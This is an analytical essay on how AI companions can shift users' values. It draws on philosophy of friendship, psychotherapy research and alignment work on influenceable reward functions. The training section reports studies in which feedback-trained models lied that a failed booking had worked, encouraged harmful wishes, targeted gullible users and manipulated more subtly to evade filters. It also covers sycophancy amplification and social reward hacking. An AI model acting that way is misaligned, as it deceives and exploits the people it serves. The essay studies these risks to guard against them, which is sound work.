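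Weijers and Munn (2022), in *Human-AI friendship*, reject the requirement that friends have the appropriate feelings, such as joy at each other's successes. In their example, Shelly and Sam wish their friend Charlie equally well. When Charlie succeeds, Shelly is overjoyed, while Sam, who is less emotional, feels little but is no worse a friend. Weijers and Munn think friendship requires mutual positive intentions and mostly rewarding interactions, and that feelings matter only as a sign of these. They conclude that real friendships between humans and AI are already possible.

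The example shows that the strength of a feeling is a poor measure of friendship. It doesn't show that someone who felt nothing could be a friend, since Sam does feel something and wants Charlie to do well. Their account also requires a companion to have intentions, which is as disputed as whether it has feelings. Even if they are right, their minimal kind of friendship doesn't include being open to change. A looser standard makes it easier for a companion to count as a friend, but the resulting friendship permits less. Two people can wish each other well and enjoy each other's company for years without either being entitled to reshape the other's religion.

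The usual objection to AI friendship is that a chatbot can't care about its user. Supporters answer that people have valuable one-sided relationships, for instance with pets that may not love them back equally. In *With Friends Like These*, Lott and Hasselberger (2025) therefore ask whether a user can be a friend to an AI. They argue that being a friend to someone means caring about their good for its own sake. An animal has a good of its own because it can live well or badly regardless of anyone's purposes. Current AI systems have no such good, so a user can't care about them in the way friendship requires.

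Helton (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Not Your Friend*, reaches a similar conclusion with the example of a record collection. Its owner can look after it by storing it properly, but this serves the owner's interests or the records' function, and nobody can do it for the collection's own sake. Helton argues that friendship is valuable partly because it is reciprocal, and that giving care depends on the other party's vulnerability as well as on the giver's attitude. On this view, a user's sincere wish to care for the companion is not enough.

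Both arguments depend on the assumption that present systems lack interests, and would have to be reconsidered for a system that had them. If the assumption is correct, they explain why Chitra can't put her companion at risk the way she could a friend, but they don't show that its influence on her is illegitimate. A novel has no interests either, and she could change her life because of one without anyone wronging her.

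The philosopher Valerie Tiberius offers a more moderate view in the University of Minnesota's *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?* and in her book *Artificially Yours* (2026). She agrees that companion chatbots can't be ideal friends, because they can't care about us, at least for now. But many human friendships fall short of the ideal and are still useful or enjoyable. Chatbots can give good advice and help some people converse better with their human friends. She mainly fears that agreeable chatbots will tempt people, especially the young, to spend less time with humans who disagree with them.

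Her view fits Ben's case well. His companion might be good for him if he uses it as practice for talking to friends and bad if it replaces them, and we could decide whether it counts as a friend without knowing which of these had happened.

### Conditions for an appropriate relationship

Manzini and colleagues set aside the question of friendship and ask what would make a relationship with an AI assistant inappropriate. They take four values from ethical writing on human relationships:

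- **Benefit:** the relationship's burdens shouldn't consistently outweigh what the person gains.
- **Flourishing:** it should leave room for the person to develop into who they want to be.
- **Autonomy:** the person should be able to make informed decisions free of others' control.
- **Care:** those with more power should attend to the needs of those who depend on them.

If an assistant has no experiences, it can't flourish or be cared for. Manzini and colleagues therefore use the values to judge what happens to the user, and they apply the duty of care largely to developers. This is a sensible substitute for mutuality, because a company can be blamed, regulated and sued even though its companion can't be shamed.

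The values can conflict, however. Omar may benefit from enjoying praise for his ambition every evening, while the same praise keeps him from developing in another direction. Manzini and colleagues expect commercial incentives to favour users' short-term wants, in this case the praise. They don't think every user must want self-improvement, and a person who only wants pleasant company is entitled to it, but the problem for Omar is that he never chose between pleasant company and self-improvement.

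They recommend that developers should not deliberately design assistants to create emotional dependence, for example by having an assistant claim to have missed the user. They also suggest learning from professions such as therapy, whose norms call for being friendly while taking steps to keep an emotional distance. A companion modelled on a therapist would have a recognised reason for changing its user without being changed in return. But many people come to a companion to escape that distance, and Ben, who wants company in the evenings, has not asked for treatment.

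## What psychotherapy research shows about changing a client's values

Psychotherapy is a useful comparison, even though Ben may not want treatment, because it is a well-studied relationship in which one person tries to change another without expecting to change in return. Since the 1950s, researchers have studied what makes therapy work and whether, besides reducing symptoms, it leads clients to adopt some of their therapist's values. Therapists have also developed rules about influencing clients, and companies could adapt some of these rules for AI companions.

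### The working alliance

In the 1970s the psychologist Edward Bordin proposed that every kind of therapy depends on a "working alliance" between therapist and client. It has three components:

- **Goals:** they agree on what the client is trying to change.
- **Tasks:** they agree on what each of them will do about it, such as keeping a diary of anxious thoughts.
- **Bond:** they trust and respect each other enough to do the work.

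Researchers usually measure the alliance by asking clients how far they agree with statements such as "My therapist and I respect each other." Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2018), in *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy*, combined results from 295 independent samples with about 30,000 clients. The correlation between the strength of the alliance and how well clients had done by the end of therapy was 0.278, which means the alliance statistically accounts for about 8% of the variation in outcomes (0.278 squared). A separate analysis of 23 samples of clients treated remotely, mostly over the internet, gave a correlation of 0.275. An effect of this size is respectable for the field, since Castonguay and Beutler (2006) attributed 10% of the variation to specific treatments.

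The correlation doesn't establish that a good alliance helps clients recover, because clients who are already recovering may warm to their therapist. The correlation was higher when clients rated the alliance near the end of therapy (0.30) than in the first five sessions (0.22). That would be expected if recovery improves the alliance, but measurements taken close together tend to correlate more strongly anyway.

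Flückiger and colleagues tested the explanation with 66 studies that reported the correlation both before and after adjusting for factors such as clients' initial condition and early progress. Adjustment lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.22, which was not a significant change. Other researchers followed clients from session to session and found that changes in the alliance were associated with later changes in symptoms. *Psychotherapy Works* also reports that therapists who build better alliances on average get somewhat better results. Together these findings make it likely that the alliance does some good. But adjustments only cover what researchers measured, and researchers can't ethically assign clients to a bad alliance.

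These studies mostly measured outcomes such as depression, drug use and dropping out, so they are evidence about whether therapy helps, not whether a change in values is legitimate. Bordin's definition is more relevant to legitimacy because it requires agreement about the goals of the change. Flückiger and colleagues give the example of a man in treatment for anxiety who tells his therapist that he trusts an expert to show him the best way forward. The therapist thanks him for his trust but says they need a common understanding of how to proceed. A strong alliance often results from negotiation, and agreeing on goals doesn't require either person to simply accept what the other wants. An AI companion would skip this negotiation if it were sycophantic or accepted the role of expert.

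### Whether clients adopt their therapists' values

David Rosenthal's 1955 study of 12 patients and their therapists included a test of moral values concerning sex, aggression and authority. Patients who improved tended to move towards their therapist's values, while those who didn't improve tended to move away. Later researchers called the movement towards the therapist's values "value convergence", or "value conversion" when they wanted to emphasise that the therapist was changing the patient.

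Researchers usually give the client and the therapist the same questionnaire at the start and end of therapy. Suppose a client first rates the importance of independence at 3 out of 10 and her therapist rates it at 8. If the client rates it at 6 at the end and the therapist's rating hasn't changed, the gap has shrunk from 5 points to 2. Researchers add up these changes across many values and check whether the clients whose values converged most with their therapists' also improved most.

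Larry Beutler and John Bergan, two psychologists who reviewed this research in 1991, concluded that successful clients tend to move towards their therapist's values. However, the therapist often judged which clients had improved. Suppose the therapist in the example believes that adults should live independently of their parents, and the client moves out of her family home. The therapist may see this as a sign of better health, even if her parents think it is selfish. Her move would then count as both convergence towards the therapist's values and improvement, even if she was as depressed as before.

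Timothy Kelly's 1990 review of the research suggests that this problem is serious. He found that convergence between clients' and therapists' values was related mainly to therapists' ratings of improvement, and much less to clients' ratings or standard tests. To avoid the problem, researchers would need to have someone who didn't know the therapist's or client's values measure symptoms.

Clients' values might also move closer to their therapists' because the clients are recovering. Depression can make nearly everything seem less important, so as people recover, their answers to questions about their values may return to those of a typical healthy adult, which are probably closer to their therapist's. Researchers could test this by checking whether clients' values end up closer to those of their own therapist than to those of therapists they have never met.

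The evidence on whether client and therapist should share values from the start is also mixed. *Values in Psychotherapy* reports that patients do well when their values are similar but not identical to their therapist's. But Vervaeke (1997), in *Client and Therapist Values in Relation to Drop-Out*, wrote that research on values and outcomes lacked unequivocal results. Overall, there is reasonable evidence that some clients move towards their therapist's values, but only weak evidence that this is why they improve.

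Therapists can influence their clients' values without meaning to. *Psychotherapy as an Exercise in Value Conversion* analyses films from the 1960s in which three famous therapists, Carl Rogers, Albert Ellis and Fritz Perls, each talked to a client, Gloria. It concludes that efforts to convert a client's values are integral to therapy, though there is less evidence that they succeed. Sharma and colleagues cite Rogers's approach in support of their view that people must discover their values for themselves. If even Rogers was trying to convert Gloria, a companion with good intentions may also influence its user's values.

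### The ethics of value conversion

Some devout Christians have avoided therapy for fear of losing their faith. The psychologist Alan Tjeltveit addressed such concerns in a 1986 article on the ethics of value conversion. He distinguished mental health values, such as taking responsibility for one's own life, from moral, religious and political values. Therapists may promote mental health values, since that is part of what clients come for. But converting clients to the therapist's religion or politics can reduce their freedom and go beyond what they agreed to, and therapists have no special competence in those subjects.

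Tjeltveit's distinction is useful, but many values fit both categories. If a therapist encouraged Chitra to put her own needs ahead of her parents' expectations, this might relieve her guilt, but it would also imply a view about what children owe their parents. In a later book, *Ethics and Values in Psychotherapy* (1999), Tjeltveit argued that therapists can't discuss ethical practice properly without drawing on ethical theory. The book's reviewer in *Metapsychology* particularly valued his reflections on the varieties of implicit influence and on the dangers and benefits of openly discussing a client's moral views.

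Therapy has several safeguards that bear on this kind of influence:

- **Informed consent:** the therapist explains the treatment, its risks and the alternatives, and returns to the subject if the plan changes.
- **Agreed goals:** the client can object when therapy moves on to something they didn't come for.
- **Supervision:** therapists discuss their cases with a more experienced colleague, especially during training. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy recommends consulting colleagues when a therapist can't keep strong personal convictions from affecting professional decisions.
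- **Professional boundaries:** therapists don't take clients as lovers or business partners, and they limit what they reveal about themselves.
- **A planned ending:** the two of them prepare for the client to manage alone.

These safeguards make it more likely that the client or a colleague will notice the therapist's influence and be able to object. They don't prevent that influence, since researchers found convergence in ordinary professional therapy. Therapists also use the safeguards imperfectly. Vervaeke reports that most therapists believe values are embedded in therapy but seldom discuss values openly with clients. A client can therefore sign a thorough consent form without learning that their values might change. Enhanced consent in psychedelic therapy is meant to address this problem.

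### Motivational interviewing and when to stay neutral

Some counsellors deliberately steer a client while relying on the client's own reasons. William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed the best-known method, motivational interviewing, originally to help problem drinkers. They assume that most people with a harmful habit are ambivalent about it, and will defend it if a counsellor argues for change.

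Suppose a man says that he enjoys drinking with his friends but was too hungover to watch his daughter's football match. A counsellor using this method might ask why the match mattered to him, summarise his answer, and ask what he would like to be different, but wouldn't lecture him about his health. The counsellor aims to draw out "change talk", the client's own statements in favour of changing, and then help him turn it into a plan. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) note in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* that clients who state their commitments more firmly in these sessions are more likely to act on them later.

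By some tests, the method clearly isn't manipulative, because the counsellor appeals to reasons the man already has and can tell him exactly what they are doing. But the counsellor gives more attention to his reasons for changing than to his reasons for carrying on, so the conversation isn't a fair hearing of both sides. This imbalance is easiest to defend when the client has asked for help changing, as a man who comes to an alcohol clinic usually has.

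Miller and Rollnick advise against such steering when there is no good professional reason to favour one choice, for example when someone is deciding whether to have a child or donate a kidney. The counsellor then stays neutral and explores both sides equally, taking care not to ask more about one or respond to it more warmly. They also warn against using the method when the counsellor has a personal stake in the outcome, especially if the counsellor has power over the client.

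Neutrality can hinder clients who want to change. In 2015 Miller and Gary Rose reviewed research on asking people to list the pros and cons of changing, and concluded that the exercise tends to weaken the commitment of those who are still ambivalent, so it would be a poor way to help a drinker who wants to stop.

In the invented cases, this advice would let Ana's companion draw out her reasons for caring less about status, because she asked it to. Chitra's companion should stay neutral about her faith. Omar's companion currently does something like motivational interviewing in reverse, responding warmly whenever he expresses commitment to surgery and ignoring his signs of interest in anything else, and it would do better to ask about both. Staying neutral may be difficult, since the chatbots that Rahman and colleagues tested were instructed not to advocate any values and still moved people's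 answers in one direction.

The warning about personal stakes applies most directly to Ben's case. The company earns money when he keeps using its app, so it shouldn't have the companion draw out his reasons for preferring the app to his friends. Encouraging him to phone a friend is less suspect because it goes against the company's interest, though he should still be free to ignore the suggestion.

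### Trials of therapy chatbots

The first randomised trial of a therapy chatbot built on generative AI tested Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College had trained on therapy dialogues written by experts. Michael Heinz and colleagues published the results in 2025. They recruited 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly gave 106 access to Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The table gives the average fall in symptom scores, on a different scale for each condition.

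| Symptoms | Therabot, 4 weeks | Waiting list, 4 weeks | Therabot, 8 weeks | Waiting list, 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 6.1 | 2.6 | 7.9 | 4.2 |
| Anxiety | 2.3 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Eating disorder | 9.8 | 1.7 | 10.2 | 3.7 |

These differences are large, and participants rated their alliance with Therabot about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with human therapists. The effect would probably look smaller against another treatment than against a waiting list, because people who are waiting have no reason to expect to improve. A waiting-list comparison also can't show whether the bond, the exercises or simply having something to do caused the improvement.

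Trials with stronger comparisons have been less favourable to chatbots. In a Ukrainian trial that Liubov Spytska published in 2025, 104 women with anxiety disorders either used a chatbot called Friend every day or saw a therapist three times a week. Anxiety fell by 30% to 35% with the chatbot and by 45% to 50% with the therapist. The chatbot may still be well worth having, because some people could use it in a war zone when no therapist was available. In another trial, whose transcripts Nepal and colleagues later audited, people who discussed their careers with a chatbot ended up slightly less committed to their plans than people who answered nearly the same questions in writing.

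The Therabot and Friend trials measured symptoms and didn't test whether people's values had changed. Someone might become less depressed and also adopt the assumptions about independence or ambition behind a chatbot's advice, but a symptom questionnaire would detect only the improvement in depression.

### A strong bond without agreed goals

People seem to bond with chatbots quickly. In 2021, Alison Darcy and colleagues, most of whom worked for the company behind the therapy app Woebot, published alliance ratings from about 36,000 of its users. Most had used the app for less than a week. On average, users rated the bond 3.8 out of 5, close to the figures for human therapists, and the whole alliance 3.36. Since bond, goals and tasks count equally, goals and tasks must have averaged only about 3.1. Woebot mostly followed scripts then, so even a fairly simple program could score well on bond.

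Bond scores are hard to interpret for a chatbot because some items ask whether the therapist likes, respects or appreciates the client. A human therapist may actually respect the client, but a user who agrees that a chatbot respects her may have been misled by its manner. A high score could therefore partly measure a false belief.

Two small studies of human therapists suggest that bond may also be the component of the alliance that least predicts treatment outcome. *The working alliance in a randomized controlled trial* compared online and face-to-face treatment for depression, and *Does the Quality of the Working Alliance Predict Treatment Outcome* followed 40 traumatised patients who had online therapy. The table gives the correlation between clients' ratings of each component and having fewer symptoms after treatment, adjusted for how severe their symptoms were at the start.

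| Treatment and symptom | Goals | Tasks | Bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face, depression (rated midway) | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Face-to-face, depression (rated at the end) | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Online, depression (rated midway) | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Online, depression (rated at the end) | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Online for trauma, depression | 0.27 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| Online for trauma, anxiety | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

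Bond has the lowest figure in every row. However, only the three highest task figures and the 0.43 for goals were statistically significant, and none of the correlations in the depression trial stayed significant when the researchers used a different measure of improvement. In the trauma study, bond predicted one other symptom, constant alertness, slightly better than goals and tasks did. People may also judge that the tasks were right because they recovered. The results are a reason not to treat bond as a substitute for goals and tasks, but they can't establish that bond matters less.

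In Bordin's theory, the bond enables people to do difficult work they have agreed to. A client who trusts her therapist may face a fear she has avoided for years. The same trust would make her more receptive if the therapist started recommending a church or an investment. A high bond score is evidence that the therapist can influence the client, and whether that influence is help or leverage depends on its purpose and who chose that purpose.

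Ana and Ben might give their companions identical bond scores. Ana could say what she and her companion are working on and complain if it turned to something else. Ben would probably find the questions about goals meaningless. His trust has no agreed purpose, so nobody has set a limit on what the companion may use it for. This isn't evidence that the companion is misusing his trust, because friends seldom agree on goals either. But if a company trained companions to raise bond scores and measured nothing else, it would increase its leverage over people like Ben without checking whether it was helping them.

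Adding the questions about goals wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a sycophantic companion could score well on agreement by endorsing whatever the user said. It could also suggest a goal and then praise the user for choosing it. A better check would be whether the user had stated the goal in their own words before the companion began working towards it, and whether the companion had ever questioned how to pursue it.

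### Which of therapy's safeguards a companion could have

Most of therapy's safeguards have some counterpart in a companion app, but usually a weak one.

| Safeguard | What a typical companion has | What a company could add |
|---|---|---|
| Informed consent | Terms of service at sign-up | A plain explanation of how users tend to change, repeated when conversations turn to major commitments |
| Agreed goals | Only those the user happens to set | A goal in the user's own words, which the user can see and edit |
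| Supervision | Automated checks for dangerous content | Independent review of how the companion influences people over months |
| Boundaries | Some limits on content, but constant availability and often declarations of affection | Rules against claiming to need the user or selling upgrades in emotional moments |
| Planned ending | None | Review dates, help with leaving, and notice before the service closes |

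Consent and agreed goals are the easiest to add, since they mostly require the company to ask questions and keep the answers. They would protect Ana well but do less for Chitra, who at first wanted to talk through her doubts and could not have named a goal without prejudging the result. She and the companion would have to agree on tasks instead. The companion might agree to help her examine both sides and not to recommend leaving or staying.

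Supervision is harder to reproduce, although a companion is in some ways easier to supervise than a therapist. A companion leaves a complete record, whereas a therapist's supervisor often relies on the therapist's memory of a session. In the Therabot trial, staff monitored the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies.

But all 106 users in that trial had agreed to take part in research. Companion users may tell an app things they would never want an employee to read. A company could let users choose whether to share their conversations with an outside reviewer, and use automated tools to look for patterns across everyone else's conversations. If thousands of users became less religious or saw less of their friends, that would be worth investigating even if no single conversation looked wrong.

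The reviewers would also need some independence. A therapist's supervisor belongs to a profession that can discipline both of them. An employee whose bonus depends on subscriptions, however, has a reason to overlook a companion that keeps people too attached. Written rules can't replace this scrutiny. The career chatbot that Nepal and colleagues audited was instructed to challenge people gently but almost never did.

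Companies could impose some boundaries without making companions cold. A companion can remember a user's birthday and ask after her mother without saying that it was lonely while she was away. Constant availability is harder to judge. A therapist's limited hours give clients time to try things out and turn to other people, but therapists limit their hours partly because they need to sleep. A companion that answers at three in the morning may be a great comfort to someone who can't sleep.

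Therapists who charge by the session also earn more when clients stay. But a therapist with a full diary can usually replace a client who leaves, and has a professional duty to stop when treatment is no longer helping. A company that runs an AI companion can serve every user at once and has no comparable duty, so it gains little by helping users reach the point where they can stop using it.

A planned ending would suit Ana, who could stop once promotions no longer troubled her and check some months later whether the change had lasted. Imposing one on Ben would make little sense, because he came for company and people don't schedule the end of a friendship. He might instead agree to take a two-week break twice a year. If he spent the first break wishing he had someone to phone, he would know he had some friendships to repair.

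## Training targets that take value change into account

A company could offer Ben review dates and a two-week break but still train his companion on ratings that rise whenever he stays longer, which would work against those safeguards. Most training targets treat what the user wants as fixed and reward the model for supplying it. A companion that can change what the user wants can also raise its score by making the user easier to please. Researchers have tried to design targets that don't reward this.

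### A model in which the user can change

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, the world changes, and a fixed reward function scores what happened. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lets the reward function change too. It depends on the person's "cognitive state", θ, and the AI's actions can alter both θ and the world. Each θ has its own scores for everything the AI might do.

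A cognitive state includes more than values. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as what the best available learning method would infer from their judgments at the time. Those judgments also reflect beliefs and moods, so Ben's θ could change because he slept badly.

Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. Bob with his original outlook and Bob as a conspiracy theorist score the AI's actions as follows.

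| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy-theorist Bob | −100 | 100 |

Each Bob would apply his scores to the other's life too. The original Bob wants the AI never to show him this material, even if he has already become a conspiracy theorist.

Now suppose developers train the system to maximise the total of Bob's scores, taking each score from Bob as he is at that step. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward:

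R<sub>θ₀</sub> + R<sub>θ₁</sub> + R<sub>θ₂</sub> + …

The first act of influence receives a penalty of 100 because the original Bob still scores it, but the conspiracy theorist he becomes scores everything after that.

| Steps so far | Total if the AI does nothing | Total if the AI influences Bob at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 |

Compared with doing nothing, influence loses 110 points at the first step and gains 90 at each later one, so its total is higher from the third step on. The original Bob would have scored the first three steps under influence at −300.

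Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who can change once and not change back. If the highest achievable long-run average score is greater with the change than without it, then training on real-time reward over a long enough period favours causing the change. This is because a gain that recurs at every step eventually outweighs any one-off loss.

A defender of real-time reward could reply that the example uses the wrong scores, and that if Bob truly dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should have scored it at minus a million. But the conspiracy theorist he becomes could raise his own scores in response, and the two could keep escalating without limit. The reply also assumes that the scores of two different selves are on a common scale, which philosophers and economists dispute.

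### Whose judgment should count

Relying on a person's original judgment can be dangerous, even though Bob's case seems to support it. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Derek Parfit, a man also named Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lived as a poet, he would hate it and score every further step at −10. An assistant that followed his original scores would motivate him to become a poet and keep encouraging him for as long as he lived, however miserable he became.

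Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose scores count. The last two columns of the table give the best policy under each objective, assuming Bob starts with his original outlook and the system plans at least three steps ahead (except under the myopic objective).

| Objective | Whose scores count | Main weakness | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person as they are at each step | Rewards making them easier to please | Convert him | Leave him alone |
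| Final | The person at the end, judging every step | Ignores any earlier objection | Convert him | Encourage him until the last step |
| Initial | The person at the start | Locks them in, and ignores later misery | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
| Natural-shift | The person as they would have been at each step without the AI | Can't improve on how they would have developed anyway | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
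| Constrained | The person at each step, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Rules out helpful influence | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Myopic | The person now, one step ahead | Misses delayed harm and makes the system less capable | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
| Privileged | One self that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose that self | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
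| Unambiguously desirable | Every self the person could become | Often permits only inaction | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

Derek's result under the final objective is the strangest. The assistant encourages him until the last step and then stops. He gives up poetry, recovers his ambition, and looks back with approval on years he hated at the time.

Only the constrained objective and the unambiguously desirable objective treat both men acceptably, and both do so by leaving them alone. The unambiguously desirable objective, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, lets a system influence someone only if every self the person could become would score the result at least as high as the result without the system. Among the policies that meet this condition, it selects one that no other can improve on for some selves without being worse for another.

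Ana's companion might pass this test, since she wanted to care less about status beforehand and is glad of it now. Chitra's probably wouldn't, because a devout Chitra would rather have had no companion than one that helped her leave her faith. The test also lets selves who may never exist veto a change. Teaching Bob to check his sources could fail because the conspiracy theorist he might have become would object. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) adds that inaction always passes, so in realistic situations the objective would often favor doing nothing.

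Developers can also change the training horizon, which is how far into the future rewards count. A companion trained only on the next rating can't learn a campaign of persuasion that takes a year to work. But a short horizon also causes a problem, which Carroll and colleagues illustrate with clickbait. Clickbait gets a click today but loses the user's trust later, and a system has a reason to avoid it only if its training counts that later loss. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Flattery could work like clickbait for a user who eventually tires of it, but a longer horizon would increase the reward for flattering a user who never does.

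### The same numbers with a different story

Carroll and colleagues then give another example with the same mathematics. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her in future even when she is tired.

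Many people would welcome the trainer's influence on Diana and condemn Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories, yet the actions, scores and effects of each action are identical in the two cases. An objective that takes only these as input can't permit the trainer to nudge Diana without also permitting the other system to convert Bob. Reward values alone therefore can't determine whether a change is legitimate.

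A fuller description than the model's might tell the cases apart. Carroll and colleagues accept that the description is incomplete but doubt that anyone could elicit everything relevant as scores. Much of what is missing is what people ordinarily consider when they judge influence, such as whether Diana hired the trainer, whether it told her the truth, and whether she could switch it off. Carroll and colleagues also don't assume that nudging her is right, because she may want to be left in peace and overriding that could be paternalistic.

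The model also cannot capture Ana's wish to care less about status, because that is a second-order preference and the model's reward functions score only actions and events. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people score the change from one reward function to another. That would record Ana's approval of her change and Bob's horror at his, but it would not settle which of Bob's scores should count if he later felt differently about having been converted.

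### Training on users' ratings

These incentives matter in practice only if training leads models to act on them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with a small language model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on this feedback, collected new conversations, and repeated the process.

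| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not hearing about the error | To lie that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | An enjoyable experience after going ahead | To leave out the drawbacks |
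| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In a further experiment on therapy-style talk, the only users who rewarded bad advice were those whose background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The others came across as independent. Even when just 2% of users rewarded bad advice, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes and to give everyone else appropriate advice. A companion that remembers months of Ben's evenings would have far more clues to his dependence than this model had.

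The experiment can't show how often this happens in real products. The researchers designed the users so that harmful replies would score well, and they concede that the advice setting was unrealistic. Conversations lasted one or two exchanges, so nobody's values had time to change. The experiment does show that a model can discover a vulnerable minority without being asked to. Mixing safety examples into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations helped more, but it sometimes led the trained model to manipulate users more subtly.

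*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) later clarified why this kind of training goes wrong. It proves that optimising for a learned reward increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the highest-scoring replies. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake in 40 of every 100 replies, but in six of the ten highest-scoring ones. Training that favours those ten will make it agree more often, even if the reward model mostly rewards clarity, and clear replies just tend to agree with the user.

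This problem has already appeared in models that serve the public. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that predictions of users' thumbs-up ratings were unsuitable as a direct target. Users tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common, and seldom gave one to a clarifying question. The team therefore used the predictions only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies. This reduces the pressure to please users but doesn't remove it, because a flattering reply can still rank first.

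A relationship can change what a user's approval means, so measuring approval better wouldn't be enough. Kirk and colleagues point out that attachment affects both what a person wants and how they perceive the system's replies. They call the resulting danger "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in ways that raise its short-term reward at the expense of the user's well-being. If Chitra grows fond of her companion, its scores may rise even if its replies don't improve.

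*Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for well-being, describes how this can lead to delusional spirals. In reported cases, users expressed fear or uncertainty about their experiences, and the chatbot kept affirming their interpretation when it could have offered a mundane explanation. A rater who saw one such reply might reasonably have called it supportive. Ratings have been misleading in less extreme conversations too. Claude's users gave more thumbs up than average to chats in which they were handing over their moral judgment, and the appeal of warm chatbots partly wore off within a month.

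### Lock-in and faster updating

The initial-reward objective does not reward a companion for making its user easier to please. It can still reward changing the user, as it does with Derek, or preventing a change. Suppose Omar's company learned his reward function two years ago, when he was set on surgery, and trained his companion to maximise it. Praising his commitment still scores well. When his interest moves elsewhere, the highest-scoring policy is to draw him back, because the score still depends on what he wanted two years ago. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

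Asking Omar again every few months might not free him from his ambition to be a surgeon. If the companion's praise has sustained that ambition, he will tell the company he still has it, and the new reward function will resemble the old one. The same would happen if a client began with an unhealthy way of thinking and a therapy chatbot had learned to endorse it. Omar might have outgrown surgery on his own, but the company has no record of what he would have said without the companion.

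Updating continuously should work better. In the simplest version of the model by Tomašev and colleagues, with one user and steady drift, the assistant's outdated record would cause an extra lag of 20 steps of drift at a learning rate of 0.1, but only 4 at a rate of 0.5. Speed matters most after a sudden change, such as a bereavement or a new vocation. In their simulations, users took much longer to recover from such a change when the assistant pulled hard and learned slowly. After an extreme shift, users whose assistant pulled strongly stayed stuck and kept using it.

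Sycophancy makes it harder for a user to notice that the record is out of date. Tomašev and colleagues give the probability of using the assistant as

exp(−γ(1 − s)d²),

where d is the distance between the user's values and the record, γ is how sensitive the user is to that distance, and s is how far sycophancy hides it. With their default γ of 5 and a distance of 0.5, an honest assistant would keep 29% of its use. If sycophancy hid most of the mismatch (s = 0.8), it would keep 78%.

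Faster updating helps Omar, whose record is out of date, but not Ben. As Ben comes to prefer the companion to his friends, an up-to-date record would include the companion's effect on him as if it were simply what he wants. Likewise, if the record updated instantly, conspiracy-theorist Bob would become the new authority. Updating therefore protects a person's freedom to change but discards the record of their earlier self, which anyone would need to check how the change came about. A company could keep the old records for that purpose without training the companion to follow them.

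### Limits on how far a companion may move someone

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will influence preferences and propose constraints on how they do it. The most direct, "bounded influence", compares the person's expected preferences under the AI with those under some baseline. If Δ(t) is the distance between the two at time t, the constraint requires that

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step, and Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B.

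They intend δ to limit the speed of change and B to limit its total size. But as written, Δ(t) measures the whole gap from the baseline, so δ caps how far a person may ever be moved from it, and a companion could move them that far in a single step. To limit speed, the formula would have to compare each gap with the one before.

The budget B penalises a change more the longer it lasts. If Ana's companion moves her by one point on some scale and she stays there for 50 weeks, that uses as much of the budget as moving her by ten points for five weeks. The budget could therefore allow a brief, drastic swing in someone's values but eventually rule out a modest, welcome change.

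The constraint also compares averages, so opposite shifts can cancel out. A companion might amplify whichever way Chitra is leaning. If she was equally likely to lean towards stricter faith or towards unbelief, her expected position would be the same as without the companion, even though it would push her hard in one direction or the other. Measuring how far the companion typically moves her across the possible paths would reveal these shifts.

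Whether a companion exceeds the limit on value change can depend on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings and a human tutor in education. Ben's companion could be compared with no companion, one that closes at midnight, or a chatty neighbour, and it might exceed the limit on one comparison but not on another. Kanwal and Tran also recognise that a limit measured from non-intervention is inadequate when a person's existing path is harmful, as in addiction.

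Even a corrected version would not show whether Ana asked to change or whether her companion deceived her. But a limit that keeps anyone's values from moving far in a month leaves time for a review, a conversation with a friend or a change of mind, so it supports consent in stages and course correction. A sensible company would let Ana raise the limit for a change she had requested and keep it low for changes nobody had mentioned.

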